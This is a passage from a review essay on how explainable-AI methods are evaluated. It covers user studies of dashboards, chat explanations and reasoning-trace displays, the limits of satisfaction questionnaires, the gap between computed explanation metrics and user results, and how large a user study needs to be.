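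One group received the advice without an explanation. A second had a dashboard whose five tabs offered a chart of one feature's general effect, SHAP scores for the case, a counterfactual explanation, a form for trying other values, and a path through a decision tree. A third group got the same five explanations through a chat, where they pressed buttons to select questions. A fourth used a version of this chat that also referred to the three features behind each participant's own first decision. The last group typed freely to a GPT-4 assistant, which chose among the five methods and put the results into words.

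The table gives average results. Its last two columns cover cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first. "Errors corrected" is the share of wrong first answers that people changed when the AI was right. "Right answers kept" is the share of correct first answers that people kept when the AI was wrong.

| Explanation | Minutes | Accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
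| None | 22 | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Chat with buttons | 52 | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Chat that refers to the person's reasons | 45 | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 62 | 63% | 48% | 11% |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance. All four groups with explanations were significantly worse than the first group at keeping a correct answer when the AI's answer was different, and the GPT-4 group was also significantly worse than the dashboard group. People in the GPT-4 group took nearly twice as long as those with the dashboard and gave up almost nine in ten of their correct answers in these cases. The AI gave the wrong answer for three of the ten applicants, so each person's figure in the last column is based on at most three cases.

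In their abstract, He and colleagues report that the chat led to better understanding than the dashboard. However, they found no significant difference between the dashboard and either of the button-based chats on their questionnaires about understanding, and they reject their own hypothesis that the chat would improve it. The GPT-4 group did worse than the other three groups with explanations on an objective measure, which compared SHAP's ranking of the features with the three features that participants said had influenced their decisions. This measure is an imperfect test of understanding, because someone could know exactly what the AI relied on and still base a decision on something else.

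He and colleagues think that both the dashboard and the chats gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, meaning they believed they understood the AI better than they did. The experiment cannot show that interactivity caused this illusion, because the dashboard is also interactive (people choose a tab and can enter new values) and the only group without interaction had no explanation. A printed SHAP chart might have made people abandon correct answers just as often, as some static formats in the previous section did.

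The comparison between the dashboard and the button-based chat is cleaner because both offered the same five explanation methods, although people could not leave the chat until they had seen at least two kinds of explanation. The GPT-4 group differed in more ways, since its members could ask anything and also read fluent text that no other group saw. Either difference could explain why they relied so heavily on the AI. He et al. added this group as a follow-up that was not in their preregistered plan.

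### Choosing what to read

Some explanations are so long that readers need help navigating them. Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this text, called a reasoning trace, can run to thousands of words. Revealing a trace gradually may help, because users in a study by Springer and colleagues, cited in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), benefited when they saw simplified feedback first.

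Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *ReTrace*, built a system that lets readers open a reasoning trace one part at a time. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro divides a trace from another model, DeepSeek-R1, into phases, such as a first solution and a period of checking, and labels and summarises each one. Readers see the phases either as coloured blocks that fill the screen or as boxes along a timeline, and can click on a phase to see its parts and then the original text.

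Eighteen people each examined three traces, one as plain scrolling text, one as blocks and one on the timeline. The traces were for a word problem, a reading question and a logic puzzle, and the researchers balanced which trace appeared in which display. The table gives medians unless marked otherwise.

| Measure | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reader's summary of the model's strategy (0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
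| Error in estimating the share of steps spent on checking (points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| People who found the step where the model became confident | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| Ease of the task (1 to 7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Workload (0 to 100, lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15 |
| People who judged correctly whether the answer was right | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| Confidence in that judgement (1 to 5) | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Compared with plain text, the blocks significantly reduced workload and the error in the estimates, and the timeline significantly improved ease ratings. People took about the same time with each display. Eleven liked the blocks best, six the timeline and one the plain text.

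The most striking number in the table is the least informative, because both visualisations displayed the share of steps in each phase, while readers of the plain text had to estimate it. The summaries have a similar problem. Two researchers marked them without knowing which display each participant had used, but participants with visualisations may only have had to paraphrase Gemini's summaries of each phase.

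The study provides little evidence about whether such displays help people trust a model when they should. The questions had answers that were easy to check, such as the number of years between 1410 and 1422, and nearly everyone judged the model's answer correctly with every display. A harder test would include traces that contain a plausible mistake. Felder and colleagues also do not claim that a trace accurately describes how the model reached its answer, so a reader may understand the trace perfectly and still be wrong about the model.

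ReTrace replaces a column of text with coloured blocks that open when the reader clicks on them, so it changes both the format and the interactivity. It also changes the content by adding summaries, labels and percentages. One participant compared the plain trace to "a book without chapters", a problem that Felder and colleagues could have addressed without interactivity by printing the same headings, summaries and percentages above the relevant passages. If people had done as well with that page as with the blocks, the clicking would have added nothing to their performance.

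The blocks and the timeline have nearly the same content and respond to clicks in the same way, so comparing them comes closer to testing the effect of format. More people found the confident step with the blocks than with the timeline, but the difference is hard to interpret with 18 participants.

### 625 displays and no single explanation

An evaluator can score the lender's bar chart as a whole, but the slider panel has no single display to score. If each of the four sliders has five positions, the panel has 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 possible displays, and an applicant may look at six of them, or just under 1%. The first is fixed because it shows her own figures. The other five can be any of the remaining 624, so there are about 776 billion possible selections, even ignoring order.

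Users learn more from some selections than from others. Suppose the panel shows only the total score, not the points for each feature, and starts at 2, one point short of approval. The applicant raises her income to £40,000 (the total becomes 3), lowers her debt to £5,000 (4), doubles her time in work to eight years (5), changes her age to 45 (still 5) and raises her income again to £50,000 (6). She has learned how all four features affect the total. Another person with the same figures suspects the lender of age discrimination. He tries four other ages, none of which changes the total, and then raises his income to £40,000. He has answered his question and found a way to get the loan, but he has learned nothing about debt.

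If researchers test both people on forward simulation, she will probably do better, although they used the same panel. The average result for a group of users is

average = Σ p(s) × r(s)

where s is a selection of displays, p(s) is the share of users who look at that selection, and r(s) is how well they do afterwards. Suppose half of the users explore as she did and get 90% of the predictions right, while the other half explore as he did and get 60%. The average is 75%. If the researchers then add a tutorial that advises people to try every slider, and nine in ten do so, the average rises to 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 60 = 87%. The lender has not changed the panel at all.

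Before their main experiment, Liu and colleagues watched 15 students use the what-if controls and saw large differences in how much they used them. Some touched them only when prompted, and others played with them so much that the sessions ran long. One student used them on the first few examples to find out where the AI's prediction would change, and felt no need for them after that. The researchers then added an animated demonstration and a message that told people on how many cases they had used the controls. The main experiment therefore tested the controls together with this encouragement, and a lender who installed the same controls without it might see different results.

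Computed measures of interactivity do not avoid the problem, because they score a revised text rather than the displays a particular user has seen. Averaging some quality over all 625 displays would give combinations that nobody views the same weight as the one everybody sees first.

### Separating information, time and choice

People who use sliders to explore a model see more of its behavior than people who read a static chart. They also tend to spend longer on the explanation, and they choose which inputs to examine. Researchers can separate the effects of these three differences by adding control groups.

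Researchers can give the static group everything that the panel could reveal. For the lender's additive model, this fits on a short printed sheet. For a neural network, they could limit the panel to a few dozen combinations and print them all. If slider users still made better predictions than readers of such a sheet, extra information could not be the reason.

A full static sheet may show its readers far more than any slider user looks at. Researchers can equalize what the two groups see by using a yoked control, a design from experimental psychology. They pair each slider user with a second person, who sees the same displays in the same order and for the same length of time but cannot choose them. Both then take the same test, so any difference between the groups must come from choosing the displays.

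Suppose people score 65% after reading the bar chart, 74% after watching somebody else's displays and 80% after choosing their own. Of the 15-point gain, 9 points come from seeing the extra displays for longer and 6 from choosing the displays. If the last two groups both scored 80%, the lender could replace the panel with a short animation.

Control may help for more than one reason. The slider user can look up whatever puzzles her, while her partner sees only what she chose. The partner may also pay less attention because there is nothing to do. A further group could watch six displays that an expert had picked to cover all four features. If this group did best, guidance would help people more than control does. Liu and colleagues consider this possible and suggest that future systems could propose counterfactuals automatically, because people may find it hard to think of useful ones themselves.

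Equal time limits are simpler to arrange. They let researchers measure which version teaches more in, say, five minutes, which matters to a lender whose customers are in a hurry. A tight limit understates how well sliders teach if people need the first few minutes to learn how they work, so researchers should let participants practise beforehand or run the experiment both with and without a limit. Correcting for time in the analysis is a poor substitute for controlling it in the experiment, as it is with static formats.

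Interaction logs record which displays each person saw, in what order and for how long. They let researchers estimate p(s) directly and check whether people who moved the debt slider do better on questions about debt. If they do, the slider may not be the reason, because people who explore more may also be more able or more motivated. To test whether exploring helps, researchers could show a reminder to explore to a randomly chosen half of the participants and compare the two groups.

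None of the four experiments had a yoked group. The table shows how closely each one matched the interactive and static conditions on information and time, and what the researchers recorded about how participants used the explanations.

| Study | Same information in both versions? | Time | Record of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | No, the static black-box version had only 20 fixed profiles | Longer with the interactive versions | Time |
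| Liu and colleagues | No, only the interactive version showed the weights | No limit, 12 minutes against 7 | Time, and the number of cases on which each person used the controls |
| He and colleagues | Nearly, for the dashboard and the button-based chats | 34 minutes with the dashboard, 45 to 62 with the chats | Time, and calls to the language model |
| Felder and colleagues | No, only the visualisations had summaries, labels and percentages | No limit, no significant difference | Time, and screen recordings |

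The GPT-4 chat would suit a yoked experiment. Participants in He and colleagues' study all judged the same kind of case, so a second group could read transcripts of the first group's conversations about the same loan applicants. If the readers abandoned correct answers as often as the people who had typed the questions, the assistant's fluent text would be a more likely cause than the ability to ask questions. Designers could then try plainer answers before removing the chat.

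## Questionnaires and what they leave out

Researchers often ask people to rate an explanation because this is easier than testing what people can do with it. Participants typically mark how far they agree, from 1 to 5, with statements such as "This explanation is satisfying". The leading questionnaires contain very little about format, and even the one designed for interactive explanations has no question about whether users could steer the explanations. In the largest comparison described below, the ratings were more closely related to trust in the AI than to the accuracy of people's answers.

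### A checklist and three scales

In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) proposed two instruments with similar items. Researchers, ideally not the ones who built the system, use the goodness checklist to assess an explanation by answering yes or no to questions such as whether it has enough detail. Users who have worked with the system fill in the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, so someone who misunderstands it can honestly give the top rating.

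The team's revised version, in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), has seven items in each list. Users rate whether they know how the system works and whether the explanation is satisfying, has enough detail, seems complete, tells them how to use the system, is useful for their goals and shows how accurate the system is. No item concerns layout, wording or the chance to ask a question. If the lender replaced its table with sliders, applicants might give higher ratings, but the lender could not tell from the ratings what had helped. On the 2018 scale, users also rated whether the explanation let them judge when to trust the system and when not to. The revision drops this item, which came closest to measuring appropriate reliance.

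To validate the 2018 scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers which items were essential. They removed one about irrelevant details, which many found confusing. Eight volunteers then rated good and bad explanations of things like cruise control and hurricane forecasts. The average totals were 42.75 and 30, a difference that could be due to chance (p < 0.08). Eight items worth up to 5 points each total at most 40, so the volunteers probably answered the original nine. The bad explanations were sparse, with irrelevant details and some false statements, so the study tested whether the scale detects poor content, not poor format.

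Holzinger, Carrington and Müller based their System Causability Scale (2020) on a common usability questionnaire. Users rate ten statements from 1 to 5, on matters such as completeness and timeliness. One statement, that they could change the level of detail on demand, concerns interactivity. It has little weight, since rating it 1 instead of 5 lowers the total by 4 points, and the lowest and highest possible totals are 40 points apart. It also covers only one kind of control. The lender's slider panel lets an applicant change her income but not the level of detail, so she could fairly rate this statement 1. Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024) report in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* that the Causability Scale has been validated only in one small pilot study in medicine.

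Wijekoon and colleagues designed a scale for "XAI experiences", in which a user receives several explanations from one system, for example through a chat. They collected 33 items from the earlier instruments and wrote seven more about interaction, which they thought those instruments had neglected. Removing duplicates left 32. Thirteen experts then judged each item's relevance, and at least ten had to find it relevant to meet the cut-off of 0.75. The final scale has 18 items.

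Two of the 32 items were "I could adjust the level of detail on demand" and "I could request more detail on demand if needed", but neither is in the final scale. One item that remains does concern format: users rate whether the presentation was appropriate for their requirements. Three others measure "engagement", which Wijekoon and colleagues define as the quality of the interaction between user and system. For these, users rate whether the explanations were consistent, whether they were delivered in a timely and efficient way, and whether the experience progressed sensibly, so a well-paced slide show that allowed no user input could get full marks on all three.

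The 238 people who tested the scale did not interact with a system either. They watched videos of a chatbot that recommends courses or a website for welfare applicants. Some saw a good version, which received an average rating of 71 out of 90, and others saw a deliberately bad one, which averaged 58. The bad versions had less varied explanations, matched the user's questions and knowledge less well, and did nothing to encourage engagement. Because these faults were all present together, the difference in ratings cannot show whether the scale responds to interactivity.

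Wijekoon and colleagues report a standardised difference of 1.76 between the versions. If the ratings followed bell curves, a simple cut-off on the total would sort about 81% of participants into the right group. A classifier trained on the answers was right only 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so the scale probably separates good from bad less sharply than 1.76 implies.

| Instrument | Who answers | Items | Main evidence for it | Items on format or interactivity |
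|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodness checklist (2023) | Researchers | 7, yes or no | Literature review | None |
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale (2023) | Users | 7, rated 1 to 5 | 35 experts and 8 volunteers, for the 2018 version | None |
| System Causability Scale | Users | 10, rated 1 to 5 | One small medical pilot | One, on changing the level of detail |
| XEQ scale | Users | 18, rated 1 to 5 | 13 experts and 238 participants | One, on whether the presentation was appropriate |

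### Judging thousands of explanations at once

Dodge and Burnett (2020), in *Position*, want better ways for researchers to judge the goodness of explanations, because each user can rate only a few. They use "satisfaction" more broadly than Hoffman and colleagues, to include forward simulation. In one forward simulation study, participants saw 14 of the AI's decisions in two hours. Designers also make far more choices than they could test with users, such as how many similar cases an explanation should mention.

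Dodge and Burnett propose that researchers judge the explanation template, which a program fills in for each case. One of their templates explained predictions about reoffending by counting similar people in the training data. For one person, the system predicted reoffending, and the explanation was that 93 of 151 similar people (61%) had reoffended. For another, it made the same prediction, but the explanation was that only 2 of 8 (25%) had, which contradicts the prediction.

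A user's rating would depend heavily on which of the two explanations she saw, although both came from the same template. She might also never see a contradiction. If one in 50 explanations contained one, a participant who saw 14 explanations would have about a 25% chance of seeing a contradiction. Researchers can instead generate thousands of explanations and plot the percentages to find out how often the template fails.

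The lender could check its format in the same way. If it drew the bar chart for every past applicant, it might find a few whose bars run off the page. A study using three invented applicants would probably miss these. But checking more charts would not show how people read them. Schuff and colleagues had to ask readers to discover that people rate longer words as more important. Someone inspecting thousands of correctly shaded sentences would have had no reason to suspect this.

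Dodge and Burnett also admit that nobody can yet measure precisely how good an explanation is. They imagine a template that mentions only the similar people who did reoffend. It would never contradict a prediction, but it would leave out part of the truth. They think most people would call this template worse, but cannot say by how much.

*Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023) presents the Explanation Scorecard, which ranks explanations on seven levels by how far they support a user who is trying to make sense of an AI. Level 1 covers lists of features, whether in text, a matrix or a histogram, so their format does not affect their rank. At Level 6 users can change the inputs and compare results, and at Level 7 the user and the system each improve through the other's feedback. Interactive explanations therefore get the highest ranks by definition. Liu and colleagues' what-if controls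 seem to qualify for Level 6, but people who used them made no better predictions than people with static help.

### Better ratings but no better answers

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared ratings with performance for seven types of explanation. They recruited 286 people online to answer 14 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, such as the best season for a hiker with allergies. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question and was wrong on five. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and when the agent was wrong, its explanation supported the wrong answer.

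Each participant saw one type of explanation or none. Afterwards they rated 30 statements about how useful and understandable the explanations were, each from 1 to 7, for a total between 30 and 210. They also filled in a separate questionnaire about trust.

| Explanation | Average rating | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 177 | 64.7 |
| Similar cases | 172 | 66.2 |
| Sentence naming the most relevant feature | 170 | 63.5 |
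| Table of feature scores | 167 | 61.8 |
| Sentence giving the share of experts who agreed | 166 | 60.5 |
| Decision tree | 164 | 61.0 |
| None | 158 | 63.1 |
| Table of probabilities | 145 | 61.3 |

People rated the table of probabilities significantly lower than every other explanation, and counterfactuals significantly higher than no explanation. But no group was significantly more accurate, faster, more trusting or more likely to follow the agent's advice. The groups had about 36 people each, so the study could have missed a small benefit. If people got around 70% of the questions right, the difference between two groups would have a 95% interval of about ±6 percentage points from chance alone.

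Across all participants, ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with trust and 0.15 with accuracy. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation in common, about 31% for trust and 2% for accuracy. Silva and colleagues conclude that explainability improves performance, but the weak correlation with accuracy could also have arisen because participants saw the correct answer and their running score after every question, and those who were doing well may have given higher ratings.

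In the two comparisons that bear on format, people rated the sentence about experts 21 points higher than the table of probabilities, and the sentence about the main feature 3 points higher than the table of feature scores. Silva and colleagues point out that both sentences contained less information than the corresponding tables. The statement "85% of experts agreed on this answer" also gives a reason to believe the answer that the figure 85% by itself does not, so the 21-point gap is not the effect of format alone.

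After each question, participants also rated one statement about whether they understood the agent's reasoning and another about whether they agreed with its suggestion. The two ratings correlated at 0.79, but reported understanding correlated with accuracy at only 0.13. When the agent was wrong, people shown decision trees reported more agreement than those shown feature scores or the sentence about the main feature, but they did not accept the wrong advice significantly more often. Silva and colleagues treat these single-statement ratings as exploratory. Still, asking people only whether they understand may largely measure whether they agree.

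### Why ratings and results diverge

One reason is that people overrate their understanding of complicated things. This is called the illusion of explanatory depth, and He and colleagues suspected it in users of their dashboard and chats. Suppose the loan applicant sees on the bar chart that she lost 2 points for her debt of £10,000, and rates her understanding of the lender's system a 5. The chart seems complete to her until someone asks how many points she would lose for a debt of £12,000. She then realises that she doesn't know whether the lender takes off a point for each full £5,000 or a fraction of a point for every pound.

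*Measures for explainable AI* notes that asking people to put their understanding into words can correct such overestimates. To compare formats, researchers could ask participants to rate their understanding, explain in writing how the lender decides, and then rate their understanding again. If ratings fell from 4.5 to 3 among people who had read the text but only from 4 to 3.7 among those who had seen the chart, the text would have created more of an illusion of understanding, despite its higher first score. A second rating would make it easier to interpret Truss and colleagues' finding that text raised perceived understanding.

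A general impression can also influence every answer. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), participants rated explanations in 30 scenarios. Scenarios that scored well on overall satisfaction also tended to score well on feasibility, completeness, trust and other qualities. Similarly, one factor dominated the answers to all 18 XEQ items. An applicant who is angry about the refusal may therefore give low marks for presentation, whatever the chart looks like. To assess the chart itself, a researcher should compare it with another display of the same decision rather than interpret its score alone.

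*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) reports an argument that neither subjective ratings nor tests of people's mental models (their understanding of the system) are good predictors of how effective an explanation is when a person and an AI work as a team. Its proponents recommend measuring the team's performance directly.

As with the predictions about defendants, someone who has learned a model perfectly will repeat its mistakes if she follows it. Suppose the lender's model makes the right decision for 70% of applicants. An employee who understands it less well, but spots a third of its mistakes and rejects none of its correct decisions, will make the right decision for 80%. She would do worse in a forward simulation test than a colleague who can predict every decision the model makes, and might well report a poorer understanding, but the lender would get better decisions from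 her.

People can also perform well without understanding. *Measures for explainable AI* cites research in which people successfully controlled a simulated industrial process with a limited or even wrong understanding of it. The paper recommends testing mental models in more than one way, since people who do well at one task may do badly at another.

### When ratings are the right measure

Some explanations are meant to be pleasant or easy to use, and for these a rating is direct evidence. *An operational framework for guiding human evaluation in Explainable and Trustworthy AI* (Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral, 2023) lists nine possible goals for explanations. It separates satisfaction (ease of use or enjoyment) from effectiveness (helping people make good decisions) and education (helping them learn and generalise). The evaluation method should suit the goal. For example, Shymanski et al.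 measured satisfaction and comprehension but not team performance, because their explanations were not meant to improve it.

Ratings can also capture effort that accuracy scores miss. Two applicants may both predict the lender's decisions correctly, one at a glance and the other with great effort. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes an experiment by Lage and colleagues in which people were less satisfied with more complex explanations. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, participants rated complexity from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex), and satisfaction was highest near 0. Designers can use such ratings to decide whether to add or remove detail, which they cannot tell from a count of features.

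People may also leave an explanation unread if they dislike it. Suppose the slider panel raises an applicant's score on a forward simulation test by 20 percentage points, but only 30% of applicants open it. The average gain is 6 points. If the table raises scores by only 10 points but 90% of applicants read it, the average gain is 9 points, and the lender should choose the table unless it can persuade more people to try the panel. A laboratory study that made everyone use the panel would wrongly favour it. Ratings of effort and preference could help the lender predict this problem before launch, but afterwards its records of who opened the panel would be better evidence.

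Trust ratings need more care because higher trust is not always better. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that an explanation should raise trust and satisfaction only when justified. Researchers could therefore collect trust ratings separately for the AI's right and wrong decisions, as Spillner and colleagues did for changes of mind. A format that raised applicants' trust equally in correct and mistaken refusals would get a higher average rating, but it would make applicants less likely to appeal the mistaken ones.

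## Do functional scores predict user results?

Researchers who propose an explanation method usually evaluate it with computed scores and without users. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that proposed such methods and found that only 22% included a user study. Relying on computed scores makes sense if a better score means that people will understand more or decide better. The few experiments that compare scores with user results only partly support this assumption.

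### How many papers involve users

In the review by Nauta and colleagues, the share of papers that offered only anecdotal evidence fell between 2016 and 2020 and the share with quantitative evaluation rose slightly, but the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Many of the quantitative evaluations were narrow. In 73 papers, researchers measured only one of the Co-12 properties, often Coherence, which concerns plausibility rather than correctness.

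A later count by Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, is far lower. They searched the Scopus database of research papers and found 18,254 with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract, of which 253 also mentioned testing with people there. After reading these 253, they excluded 16 as off topic and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested a method with people.

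The gap between 22% and 0.7% comes mostly from how the two teams counted. Nauta and colleagues read the main text of every paper, so they could find a user study described anywhere in it. Suh and colleagues read only papers whose title or abstract contained "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so an abstract that mentioned only "a user study" would not have qualified. Suh and colleagues' 18,254 papers also include some that use explanations for scientific discovery, while Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method at one of twelve leading conferences.

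The 0.7% is therefore a lower bound, and the true figure is probably much higher. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise it to only 7%. For new methods at leading conferences, I would trust the 22%, although its data end in 2020.

Of the 237 papers on topic, 109 used the language of human testing but tested nothing on people. Some of these compared their explanations with labels that people had written earlier, and others called their method explainable by design. Of the 128 that did test on people, 13 did not report the number of participants. In many of the tests, researchers asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, yes or no, or compared it with a baseline that had grammatical errors or faulty logic.

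### The arguments for each approach

The main advantage of functional scores is speed. Small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than anyone could show to users. Other teams can also get the same scores by running the same program, and the scores aren't affected by users' preference for simple explanations that match their expectations. Nauta and colleagues also warn, citing research on human–computer interaction, that testing with users too early can kill creative ideas or promote poor ones.

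Repeatable scores can still be misleading. A deletion test must replace the deleted feature with something, such as a grey patch. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) points out that an explanation method scores better if it uses the same replacement in its own calculations. Different tests of correctness may also disagree. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark called M4, in which common tests for feature attributions correlated only weakly with one another and could rank the same methods differently. This gives researchers some room to choose a test that favours their own method.

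User studies measure whether explanations serve their purpose. Suh and colleagues compare an untested explanation to a drug sold without clinical trials. They also describe an explanation as a signal, and argue that nobody can claim it works without checking that it was received. They want this check even for methods that experts helped design, because earlier research found that such experts can be vastly overconfident about how well they understand the result.

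Critics quoted by Nauta and colleagues say that user study results are rarely replicable or even comparable, and that online platforms often pay participants badly. A study may also fail to separate the quality of the explanation from that of the model. If the lender's model refused a reliable applicant because of her postcode, and the explanation correctly gave that reason, participants might rate the explanation poorly because the model's decision was bad.

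Forward simulation avoids much of this problem because participants have to match the model's output, whether or not it is sensible. It also offers some protection against the appeal of simple explanations, since someone who likes a simple but false explanation will tend to mispredict the output. Suh and colleagues respond to concerns about biased or unrepresentative participants by arguing that the standard datasets for testing AI models have the same faults and researchers use them anyway. That is a fair argument against skipping user studies altogether, but college students are still not a good substitute for pilots or doctors.

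### What a user study costs

The number of participants depends mostly on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose 70% of people can predict the lender's decision from a table and 80% can do so from a chart, and each person makes one prediction. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group needs

n = [1.96 √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2)]² / 0.1² ≈ 293

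people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level, the 0.84 from the 80% chance, and 0.75 is the average of the two success rates. Comparing the two formats therefore takes 586 people. If the chart raised the rate only to 75%, each group would need about 1,250.

Asking each person more questions brings the number down. If 20 answers from one person were as informative as one answer each from 20 people, 15 people per group would be enough. They are less informative because some people are simply better at the task. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, allowed for this when they planned a study with 20 test questions per person. They assumed that people's scores would have a standard deviation of 17.3 percentage points. On that assumption, telling 70% from 80% takes

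n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.173² / 0.1² ≈ 47

people per group.

User studies with lay participants are inexpensive. Colin and colleagues paid participants $1.40 for five to eight minutes and estimated that testing one method on one task with about 30 people costs about $50. Cost is a better reason to skip user studies when the intended users are specialists, but a larger budget will not solve the problem of recruiting, for example, 47 heart surgeons for each group. Suh and colleagues found several papers with only two or three domain experts.

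### Changing correctness and nothing else

Baer and colleagues varied how correct the explanation was and kept its look the same, whereas a good experiment on format would do the opposite.

The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each curve wandered at random over 200 points, and the researchers had added one peak for class A or one valley for class B, 30 points wide. The random movement produced bumps of similar size, so participants could not tell from the curve alone which bump mattered. A heatmap highlighted the place that had decided the class, and participants then had to look at the shape of the curve there.

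The researchers simulated the AI with a rule they had set themselves, so they knew the correct explanation exactly and could make it less correct by a chosen amount by moving the highlight sideways. At 70% correctness, 21 highlighted points fell on the real peak or valley and 9 on the random curve beside it. Each person saw only one level of correctness. They made 20 practice predictions, learning the AI's answer after each, and then 20 test predictions without feedback.

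| Correctness | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Compared with fully correct explanations, accuracy was 14.6 points lower at 70% correctness (95% interval 7.0 to 22.2) and 16.5 points lower at 55% (9.0 to 24.0). The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with an estimated fall of 6.6 points and an interval from a fall of 14.8 to a rise of 1.7. Scores in the top group varied more than the researchers had planned for. Given that variation, their one-sided test would have needed about 125 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 6.6 points.

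Accuracy was only 1.9 points lower at 55% correctness than at 70%, and the researchers could rule out a fall of 10 points or more. They suggest a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, below which further errors no longer matter. I am less sure, because at 70% people were already so close to guessing that they had little accuracy left to lose. Scores from twenty random guesses have a standard deviation of 11.2 points, not far below the 13.1 and 12.5 in the two lowest groups, where nobody scored above 75%. The estimated falls from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70% were also similar, at 6.6 and 8.1 points. A steady decline that stops at chance would produce much the same four averages.

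The overlap between the highlight and the real feature would have ranked the four groups correctly, but it would have been a poor guide to what individual participants learned. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of the predictions right, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. Nine named a wrong feature and two reported no pattern. These 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without working out what the AI was doing, or may have found the pattern hard to put into words.

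Some participants may not have understood the format itself. Across the four groups, 23 participants described only the highlighted areas and never mentioned the shape of the curve. A correctness score cannot detect this failure, because the highlight may still be in the right place.

Participants also rated five statements from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. With fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% correctness 40% still agreed, and at 55% correctness 37% did, although as a group they predicted hardly better than chance. Correlations between ratings and accuracy ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 at full correctness and were mostly near zero at the other levels.

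Ratings could not be expected to track accuracy at the two lowest levels, because differences in accuracy there were mostly luck. The 85% group is better evidence because its members still differed a good deal in how well they predicted, yet most of their ratings had almost no relation to their scores. People who test real methods seldom know how correct the explanations are, so they cannot tell whether satisfied users have understood anything.

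Every group had a heatmap, so the experiment cannot show whether a misplaced highlight misled people or just failed to help. Real methods also make other kinds of error, such as scattering importance over the whole input.

### Seven scores for counterfactuals

Liedeker and colleagues asked whether the usual scores for counterfactual explanations match people's opinions of the explanations. They trained models on three public datasets to predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, which of seven obesity levels a person has, and whether a patient has heart disease. They then generated counterfactuals with a single method and chose 85 that covered the range of scores. They presented each one as a short text and a table of the original and altered cases, with the changes highlighted. They calculated seven metrics.

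| Metric | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | The number of features that change |
| Proximity | The total size of the changes |
| Closeness | The average distance from the altered case to the five nearest real cases |
| Diversity | How independent the changed features are of one another |
| Oracle score | The probability of the new class according to the model, times the same probability according to a second model |
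| Trust score | The distance to the nearest other class, divided by the distance to the new class |
| Completeness | The changed features' share of the importance of the top five features |

All three of the loan applicant's routes to approval have a sparsity of 1, since each changes one feature, but they differ in completeness. If the importance values are the lender's points, ignoring their signs, the total is 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6. Earning more then has a completeness of 3/6, or 50%, paying off debt 33%, and staying longer in work 17%. The applicant might still prefer to hear about her debt if that is the only thing she can change.

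The 167 participants each rated 12 explanations, so each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings. They judged whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The researchers averaged the five answers into a combined score.

Over all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined score, at 0.31, or about 9% of the variation. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in size. Results conflicted between datasets. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with several ratings, at −0.38 to −0.64. For obesity, diversity, the trust score and completeness correlated positively with several ratings, at 0.37 to 0.52. For heart disease, no correlation was significant.

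Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but richer explanations for obesity. They may have read the ratings in the wrong direction. On their scale, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", and they do not mention reversing it. Understandability had the lowest average, 1.87, which more likely reflects mild approval than the explanations' worst feature. If the correlations use the same coding, a negative correlation means that higher metric values went with better ratings, so the mushroom raters preferred more and larger changes. Either way, the pattern differs between datasets.

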